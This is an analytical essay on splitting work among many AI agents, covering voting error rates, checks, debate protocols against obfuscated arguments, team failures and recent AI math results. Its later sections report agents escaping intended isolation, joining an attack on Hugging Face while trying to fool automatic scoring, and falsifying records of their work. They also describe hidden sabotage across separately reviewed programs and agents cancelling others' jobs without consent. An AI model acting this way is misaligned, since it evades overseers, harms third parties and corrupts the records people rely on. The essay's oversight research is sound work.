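*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same puzzle to test a system called MAKER, which makes a separate call to a language model for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns one move and the resulting position. Ordinary code discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format, and each remaining reply counts as a vote. The system repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then gives the position from that answer to the next call.

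To calculate how well this works, Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly *k* more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k* times as likely as the second. Those are therefore the odds that the right answer wins a step, and the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

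(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

For a million steps at 99.9% accuracy, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (*k*) | Odds that a step is right | Chance of no mistakes | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 to 1 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | about a million to 1 | 37% | about 2 |
| 3 | about a billion to 1 | 99.9% | about 3 |

Tripling the number of calls raises the chance of finishing the task from almost zero to nearly certain. A billion steps would need a lead of only four for the same 99.9% chance of success. The lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, *s*, so the total number of calls grows as *s* ln *s*. The calls for one step can run at the same time, so the running time grows only in proportion to *s*.

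The cost rises exponentially, however, with the number of steps in each call, because a vote is useful only if the call gets every step right. With *p* at 99.9% and the lead fixed at three, ten steps per call would add about 1% to the cost, 1,000 would nearly triple it, and 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. The case for making the pieces as small as possible depends heavily on the error rate. A model that makes one mistake in 1,000 steps could take dozens of steps per call at little extra cost, if its accuracy didn't fall as its text got longer.

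### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER on the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, and required the winning answer to lead by three votes. The system made every move correctly. In earlier tests, single models had usually failed once the puzzle had more than five or six disks.

They had first estimated the error rates and costs of several models. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made the fewest mistakes per step, but using gpt-4.1-mini and correcting its errors was thousands of dollars cheaper. A short, simple program can solve the puzzle, so the result is interesting because of how reliable the system made an unreliable model.

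Discarding long and malformed replies was important because it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones, though they were too rare to affect the average error rate much. The format check also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so it partly checked correctness too.

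One step still needed 18 votes before the correct answer won. The largest disk on one peg was 14 and the top disk was 2, but some replies were based on 14 being the top disk, which made an illegal move look legal. Meyerson and colleagues could not explain why a few steps were so much harder than the rest.

The conditions were unusually favourable. Every prompt included the two-sentence strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. The task's whole state was a list of 20 numbers on three pegs, so no summary had to leave anything out. The right answer was by far the most common one at nearly every step, and code could immediately check whether two answers were the same. Two proposals for an experiment, by contrast, will almost never match word for word, so a vote on them would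 need another model to determine which proposals agree.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) points out that this last component limits the whole arrangement. If the part that combines the votes fails once in 1,000 steps, adding more voters cannot reduce the failure rate below that.

### When the same mistake wins the vote

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and that the right answer is more likely than the wrong one on every step. Suppose a model gets a particular step right only 40% of the time, and always makes the same mistake otherwise. If an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the right answer wins 23% of the time. If it needs a lead of ten, the right answer wins less than 2% of the time, so extra votes make the result worse.

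*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a much shorter puzzle. A row of *n* red checkers and a row of *n* blue ones must swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. Pushkin and Abbé supplied the strategy, made a separate call for each move and required a lead of three votes, as in MAKER. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 checkers on each side, 16% with 12 and never with 13, which takes 195 moves.

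Most steps were easy, but on a few o4-mini was wrong more than half the time, usually because it dropped a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Such slips are less likely in Towers of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number. A task with 195 steps can therefore be harder for a voting system than one with a million.

Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, for questions with two answers, the error rate of a group of voters approaches the share of questions that each voter is more likely to get wrong than right as the group grows. If one step in a million is like that, a task with a million randomly chosen steps has a 37% chance of avoiding them all, however many votes each step receives. Raising that chance to 99.9% would require such steps to be as rare as one in a billion.

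Sampling is a poor way to find steps that a model always gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues tested gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 random steps and found none that it got wrong both times. But if the full puzzle had contained 100 such steps, a sample of that size would have missed all of them about 38% of the time. The complete run could establish whether any existed only because the right moves were already known.

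Correlated errors can also make a large group of voters much less useful than it seems. Aksu calculates that if any two voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of 1,000 voters vary about as much as those of ten independent ones. Adding voters still brings the group closer to the right answer, only more slowly, if voters tend to favour that answer in every case, but the majority vote will fail on any case that makes most of them wrong.

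Using different models might help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that models tended to struggle with different steps. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Mistakes in research judgements are probably more like these legal errors, because they often come from an argument that sounds right to everyone.

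*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) examined votes from 28 language models on four tasks and also concluded that larger groups leave some errors in place. It suggests setting the number of votes needed for approval according to whether a wrong approval or a wrong rejection would be worse. A project might require near-unanimity to accept a safety argument but only a simple majority to reject one. That would let fewer bad arguments through but reject more good ones, and it wouldn't catch an error that nearly every voter shares.

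The same computation could instead go to one agent that thinks for longer. Anchan and Sen show that many parallel attempts do better only if the failures they share are rarer than the mistakes the single agent still makes after long thinking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists reliable voting among agents with correlated failures as an open research question.

### Why a check can do more than a vote

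A check that uses evidence the model calls didn't use can remove a popular wrong answer. In Checkers Jumping, the most common mistakes produced a board with too many or too few checkers. Pushkin and Abbé did not allow the models to use tools, but a line of code that counted the checkers would have rejected those boards. The right answer could then have won the vote even if most calls got it wrong.

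Aksu shows that passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the probability that the check accepts a right answer divided by the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a model is right 55% of the time, and each check accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each check passed then multiplies the odds by four, so an answer that passes five independent checks is right 99.9% of the time. Aksu estimates that voting alone would need about 1,400 answers to be as reliable. But if five reviewers read the same document and have the same blind spot, their checks are not independent, and the extra reviewers add little.

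Checking matters even more in a branching tree like HCH. Suppose each question depends on three subquestions, workers answer the lowest questions correctly 55% of the time, and anyone given correct answers combines them correctly 90% of the time. With one level of subquestions, the final answer is right 15% of the time. With two levels, it is right 0.3% of the time. With four levels, the tree has 121 questions, and Aksu calculates that seven independent checks on each would raise the chance that every answer is correct to about 99%.

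*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) describes a more favourable case, in which an agent may fail to answer but never gives a wrong answer. Other agents can then often work out the missing answers. This reasonably describes a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time. The paper explicitly excludes confidently wrong messages and correlated failures, which are the main danger when the agents are ordinary language models.

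Pushkin and Abbé's own remedy was to ask for eight moves at a time, instead of one, when the first votes on a step disagreed. They requested these sequences from both the current position and the one before it, discarded any that contradicted moves already made, and used the rest to vote on the disputed step. This raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers on each side from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens as simple voting.

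It helped because some steps were hard only as a starting point. In a version with 15 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier, so the smallest possible pieces were too small. The method can still fail if all the first votes agree on a wrong answer, because it then never looks ahead. With 17 checkers on each side, GPT-5.2 would have failed this way so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the first round to 70 votes.

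### Carrying out a plan and finding one

In both puzzles, people had supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from the insight needed to come up with one, and say their main experiment tested only execution. They also made a small attempt to have agents break up a problem themselves, using multiplication of large numbers. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, while others voted on the proposals. The process repeated until the pieces were small enough to solve directly. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with six digits. This is a real step towards automatic decomposition, but schools already teach a way to break multiplication into smaller steps, so the agents didn't have to discover one.

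Later systems for harder problems have mostly used larger pieces. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a system for research in mathematics, chooses a strategy, then divides the work into substantial subproblems, with an explicit instruction to avoid "tiny bookkeeping steps". *QED* (2026) separates planning a proof from writing it, but has one agent write the whole proof. If the attempt fails, another agent decides whether to retry the plan or start a new one. *Maestro Order* (2026) divides a problem only when it can check each part and the parts are either independent or clearly ordered.

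Two studies support this caution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Barrak's study of a team with a planner, a worker and a critic. A flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers introduced faults into the messages between agents. Teams that worked in a chain or under a coordinator then completed only about 3% of their tasks, while teams of equals completed 53%, because the correct information could still arrive by another route.

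In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) varied only how finely a tax calculation was split. One agent doing all five parts got 72% of the cases right, five agents doing one part each got 77%, and two arrangements in between got 83%. With only 40 cases, the intermediate arrangements' advantage over the five-agent team was too uncertain to meet the standard Santos had set in advance. A false but plausible record hurt the more finely divided teams most, while every arrangement coped well when an agent failed to reply.

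Voting is especially unsuitable for finding a new idea, because the right idea is likely to be rare at first. If only one call in 100 produces the approach that would solve a problem, while 30 produce the same familiar approach that won't, a vote will choose the familiar one. But 500 independent calls have a 99% chance of producing the right one at least once. This supports Christiano's suggestion of generating many candidates and testing them, provided the project has a way to recognise the right one. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this once somebody has turned the idea into a complete formal proof.

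## Whether checking every part makes the whole safe

Even if the votes and checks succeed and every result in a large project is correct, the results may still do harm once somebody puts them together. For example, one AI agent might be able to read a company's customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can if the first agent passes the records to the second.

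*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that testing agents separately cannot rule out harms of this kind, however well developers design each one. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that can send each other numbers. These proofs rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that any particular project is dangerous. A developer who knows which abilities are harmful together can keep them apart. But checking every combination is infeasible, because a million results form about 500 billion pairs, and some harms may require three or more results.

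### Good intentions without a view of the whole

Yudkowsky doubted what a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" could invent, and he also doubted that its members' good intentions would govern what it did. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he points out that the person in Searle's room can't even get the room to order the food they like, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Letting members break the rules when something seems wrong doesn't help much, because they can't judge the purpose of a calculation they don't understand.

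Christiano still answered that misalignment comes from searching for the wrong thing, and in the comments he listed three ways such a search could arise in a combined system. People might add one deliberately to stay competitive, persuasive ideas might spread among the workers, or a worker might sometimes start pursuing a goal of its own. A critic accused him of claiming to have removed these pressures. He replied that he aimed to remove them and thought there were plausible ways to do it.

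Even a careful reviewer may be unable to see the harm. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while also sending out phone signals, which would pass any test of how well it solves the cube. He calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A test can show that a result does X, but it can't rule out that someone, possibly the AI that wrote it, also designed it to do some unwanted Y.

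In a divided project, a dangerous flaw may not appear in any single result. Suppose one program in the tamper-proof chip monitor slows its clock when the chip gets hot, to save power, and another discards any reading whose time disagrees with the data centre's clock. Both programs pass their tests, but together they let an owner hide a training run by letting the chips overheat. An AI that wrote both programs could have planned this, but it could also happen by accident, and the programs' reviewers would see the same thing either way.

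Yudkowsky thought the problem gave careless developers an advantage, because they can train a system on the test for X and stop there, while careful developers have to solve new problems first. He guessed that such difficulties would add about two years to a careful project. Christiano was relying on inspection by a more capable overseer and on a search for situations that would make the system misbehave. He said he would largely accept that he was doomed if Yudkowsky convinced him that either was impossible. In a divided project, the overseer would also have to examine the results together, since inspecting the author of each program separately might not reveal the problem with the clocks.

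Spot checks work poorly if the harm is rare. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that predicts the messages of human workers and puts one millionth of its probability on harmful messages that no worker would write. Comparing its predictions with a million real messages would give odds of only about 2.7 to 1 against it. Seven million messages would raise the odds to about 1,100 to 1, but if each took a person a day's thought, collecting all seven million would take about 28,000 years of work. Christiano thought that clever mathematics could reduce the requirement to a small, fixed number of samples for each bad predictor.

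### Judging an argument one step at a time

Christiano wanted to divide the checking as well as the work. Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument when each saw only one step.

An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using quotations from the review and, in the longer versions, subclaims. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges found every step likely.

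There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones, and the longest arguments had about four steps on average. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When they judged the longest arguments step by step, Ought could set the rules for combining their estimates so that the group accepted ten of the true claims and one of the false ones, which made the group right 69% of the time. Nine of the arguments for false claims had a step that the judges found very weak, compared with one of the arguments for true claims. People who had never read the review could therefore sometimes find the faulty step.

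But Ought chose those rules after seeing the results. Another reasonable setting was right only 59% of the time, and rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, and they tended to believe even false claims.

They were especially bad at noticing missing evidence. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. These sound convincing together, but none shows that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could use only quotations, so they couldn't point out the gap.

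Other flaws were visible only in the context of the whole review. A claim that a film was about high-school activists relied on quotations that called the activists "kids" and "brats". Remarks scattered through the review made it clear that they were adults, but no short quotation could show this.

Better instructions, trained judges or AI judges might reduce these mistakes. But the longer a sound argument is, the more likely it is to be rejected if every step must pass. If judges wrongly reject 1% of sound steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 96% of the time, but one with 200 steps passes only 13% of the time. Relaxing the rule would let more false arguments through.

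### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A careful reader of the review could have found the flaws that Ought's judges missed. Barnes and Christiano had been testing debate with human debaters and judges. In December 2020, their *Debate update* described a harder case, in which even the person making a false argument doesn't know where it goes wrong.

For example, a quick test can show that 8,051 is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and divides the claim into five parts: it has no factor from 2 to 20, from 21 to 40, from 41 to 60, from 61 to 80, or from 81 to 89. The ranges stop at 89 because any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 89.7. Only the last part is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

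Anyone can find that mistake with a calculator. But Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody knows. If the dishonest debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, only one of the million claims is false. The honest debater knows that one must be false, but neither debater knows which. Dividing each range further only produces more claims that are nearly all true.

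The honest debater can offer a proof that the quick test works. The dishonest debater can then claim that the proof must contain a mistake, without saying where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick, because a short proof about a test looks very different from a search for factors. But they could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including ones about melting icebergs and a ball on a string. The debater chooses a statement that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the statement is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to defend almost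 anything.

They call these obfuscated arguments and conclude that the problem limits amplification as well as debate. If nobody can identify the bad step, people can trust a large argument only if they can search all of it, or if it would hold even if several steps were wrong. The project with a million subtasks takes the first option by having somebody review every document, which works only if the reviewer can settle each one in half an hour. If reviewers can never be more than 99.99% sure of each step, they should expect about 100 mistakes in a million steps, and they won't know which steps are wrong.

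Experts also often have good reasons for confidence that they can't break into steps a layperson can check. In one honest argument about physics, the debaters had written more than 20 statements and finished only one branch. To prefer the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

### Debate rules that reject fragile arguments

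Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a way to reward honesty even when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true and how that depends on whether the others are true. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and earns points if it is right. The two AIs repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

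Suppose the prover divides a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true while saying that exactly one is false, so the main claim must fail. The prover has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. It will usually pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is only one percentage point too low, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

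An honest prover can win because the rewards increase at each level. If the estimator lies about the main claim, it must either contradict itself later or keep lying until the human judge corrects it. The prover then wins more points than it lost earlier.

This requires the honest prover to know the answers to its own subclaims. It also requires the argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*.

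Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the supporting studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. Each supporting study would therefore need a one-in-four chance of being wrong, so *ρ* is 4. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, one wrong step ruins it. Each step then needs only a one-in-1,000 chance of being the wrong one, so *ρ* is 1,000.

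If the prover's only honest argument is unstable, the prover may lose, so the protocol can fail to accept a true answer, though it still discourages false ones. The estimator may also need a lot of computation, which grows with 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims at each level. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. In the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem caused by their earlier definition of stability.

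*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The opponent wins at once if it shows that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes. Otherwise, it chooses a subclaim to check at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each subclaim matters. If the prover falsely says that two thirds of the studies support the drug, checking one of those studies at random has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one that doesn't. If the prover says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single mistake could change the answer, so the opponent can win at once.

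Checking random paths through an argument can take far fewer judgments than checking every claim. Suppose each claim depends on 99 others and the argument has five levels. Checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. With *ρ* equal to 4 at every level, checking one random path has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie, so about 4,700 attempts would catch it 99% of the time. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every question, while the earlier one applied only on average.

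Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query for answers. If all 99 subclaims must be true, *ρ* is 99 and the saving disappears. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes another protocol that needs robust arguments, but tests it only on simple majority votes about 50 selected images.

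This is a serious limitation for anyone trying to prove that a project's result is safe. Such a proof often has to rule out every hidden channel, missing permission check and dangerous combination of parts, and one exception can defeat it. Designers could make the argument more stable with several independent safeguards, each able to prevent the harm alone, but they would then have to show that the safeguards are independent. The protocols also assume that the human judge is right about the smallest claims, but Ought's judges were often wrong about them.

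### When no agent takes responsibility

Experiments with teams of agents show a more ordinary way for checks to fail. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. In some runs one agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager divided it among eight coders.

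With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A laboratory therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

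Srinivasan and colleagues attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. They had another model read the agents' transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that patients would be harmed, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they did so consistently with only one model.

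Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. Making one coder responsible, with permission to change any file, worked much better. The best remedy also had the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. It brought the teams to about the single agent's level on sepsis with every model, and close to it on news with every model except Opus 4.6.

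This is direct evidence against relying on a check of each part. The safety lead could also run the finished program on patients whose diagnoses it already knew, an advantage many projects will lack.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse than a single coordinator in all four settings. In one, agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team whose members could talk to one another achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. The GPT and Qwen models often stopped or reduced other agents' jobs without their consent.

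In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar. Sometimes the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents then failed to find the patient a place in time, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end. Better messages alone would not have prevented these failures, because the agents weren't acting on what they knew. Clear instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish each booking raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

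These agents had partly conflicting aims, unlike the workers in an ideal decomposition. But a project could create similar conflicts by giving the case team and the alarm team separate targets and a shared $200 limit. A leader also helped in the computing-budget setting. With a clear rule for ranking jobs, the leader did better than the coordinator in teams of four and eight, but not in the largest teams.

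### Supposedly isolated agents that worked together

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

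Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Agents joined it even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks. One agent began assigning work to others, who passed some of it on, and it became in effect an integrator that OpenAI had not appointed. The group achieved things no member could have achieved alone.

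About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained false records of what an agent had done, although the falsified parts were small. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents whose analysis was often unreliable.

The agents in this test had tools and could run for a long time. A call that only returns a document has fewer ways to contact other calls. Still, the incident shows how risky it is for a safety plan to treat agents as weak just because each is supposed to work alone.

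### What the safeguards would have to achieve

Isolation would have to close every route between calls except the documents that reviewers approve. The routes to close include shared storage, software and any service where one call can leave a trace for another. Reviewers would also have to catch messages hidden in the approved documents, since a plan could continue through those. But isolation can make other failures worse. A coder who can't see the complete sepsis program can't notice that it sends sick patients home, so the project has to let somebody other than the workers see the whole program.

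Records would have to show what each agent actually did, in a form that people can use and agents cannot alter. Reading 70,000 messages at one a minute would take nearly 1,200 hours, so a large project will need AI summaries, and somebody will have to test whether they omit important events. Text records would also miss much of what happens if models exchange internal representations, as Drexler expects. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that replacing text with trained links that carry such representations could change how agents responded to harmful requests, even when the agents stayed the same and developers had trained the links only on harmless tasks. Retraining the links reduced the harmful responses but sometimes made the agents worse at their work.

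A whole-system reviewer would have to test the assembled result, look for effects that nobody requested, and have the authority to change any part or stop the project. Tests can cover only a sample of what might happen. Ten agents with 1,000 possible states each, for example, have 10^30 possible combined states. The reviewer therefore has to understand the design well enough to know where to look, and a person may not be able to do that for a project with a million parts. An AI might, but it would need to see the whole project and have power over all of it. The project's safety would then depend on an AI without tight limits, even if every other call remained limited.

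## How recent AI results in mathematics and software were produced

In the second half of 2026, AI systems proved several theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, often with many agents working at once. These results don't by themselves show that dividing work among many limited agents succeeds, because a few very strong agents with plenty of time could also have produced them. The developers' accounts mostly suggest that strong agents were the reason, but they omit some details needed to be certain.

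Three projects for which the developers gave fairly full figures were very different in size:

| | Navier–Stokes equations | Zeros of the zeta function | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Task | Find a new proof | Find a new proof | Make a known proof checkable by computer |
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | About 60 | Dozens |
| Time | 88 hours | A day and a half, after a failed session | 11 days |
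| Text the agents wrote | 130 billion tokens | 31 million tokens | 6 billion tokens |

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

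On September 1, OpenAI set an internal model to work on every open Millennium problem and a few easier ones. The model ran as groups of agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message others in their own group. The Navier–Stokes problem can be settled in four official ways, two that prove the fluid always stays smooth and two that prove it may not. OpenAI gave these opposite goals to separate groups.

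Nearly 100 agents then solved an easier problem, the same question for a fluid without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents onto it from the other problems, gave them the solution to the easier one, and switched them to a newer version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others, including the group that went on to find the proof.

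The arrangement was much more like competing research teams than a tree of small questions, with each group working on the whole problem. People chose where to concentrate the effort, and Codex did some of the integrator's work.

While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages, about one for every 48,000 tokens (36,000 words) they wrote. If the same 10,000 agents had written all the text, each would have produced 13 million tokens on average. By comparison, each call that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle one move at a time usually produced fewer than 700 tokens.

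Nobody could have approved each message before another agent read it. At one message a minute, reading them all would take 45,000 hours, so more than 500 people would have had to read nonstop for all 88 hours. OpenAI reports that it monitored and isolated the agents, which is much looser supervision.

OpenAI's announcement leaves out how long each agent ran, how much earlier work it could see, and how the winning group divided the problem. An agent that repeatedly cleared its context and restarted from notes would have worked much like a chain of short calls. Without those details, readers can't tell from this run whether long, continuous work was necessary.

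### The dispute over the method

The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who is employed by Anthropic, had been working on related problems in their own time, with help from several AI models. They were extending a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, to whom Scientific American also traces the approach. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made solutions of fluid equations blow up by applying a carefully designed but rough outside force. In August, Buckmaster and Alpöge achieved blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

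Buckmaster argued that nobody reaches the smooth-force route to Navier–Stokes in a few days by giving a model the problem statement. He also said that OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. He did not claim to know whether OpenAI used his data.

OpenAI says that it started its work because of a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It credits the pair with first solving the Euler equations with an outside force, and says its own agents solved a different version, with no outside force.

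Workers who each see only a small piece of a problem have difficulty choosing a promising route, so it matters where this one came from. The official problem already allows a smooth outside force, and OpenAI told some groups to pursue that option. The agents could also look up published research. So even if OpenAI's account is entirely right, people may have supplied much of the direction. The agents still had to find a construction that worked, and their separate Euler result suggests they did more than fill in somebody else's plan. Neither side's account describes thousands of narrowly informed workers arriving at the central idea together.

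Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than the 10,000 agents had produced. The two mathematicians worked closely with AI and spent many months on the programme, whereas the agents took 88 hours.

### A few agents with the key ideas

Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) lists what the agents contributed to a smaller project on the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the important zeros of a particular function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of these zeros. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

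Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to attempt the full hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. Two of them developed the key ideas, using suggestions from 13 others. Another 30 looked for new ideas without success, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement, so it was Claude that integrated the subagents' work.

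Half the subagents therefore found nothing new. This fits Wentworth's remark that a large group can beat one person simply because one member does a very large share of the work, and Christiano's suggestion of generating many candidates and testing them. The breakdown gives little support to the idea that a discovery can be divided evenly among workers who don't understand it.

The proof combined recent work by four mathematicians with a paper Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. Seeing that the two could be combined required understanding both. A tree of specialists might manage this by asking the right questions, but this is much easier for a model that already knows both subjects. Limiting what each call knows would remove that advantage.

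Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), reports that the company's research system proved it. The system ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model and had a complete proof on the third day. It then improved the result twice while working on related problems.

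The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture draws on several existing lines of work, including ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Four researchers who had already settled a special case studied the proof and began writing a shorter explanation for other experts. But the result is poor evidence about decomposition until somebody separates what PSI's system contributed from what the model contributed. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he did not know what role the system had played, although PSI had told him about the proof several weeks before announcing it.

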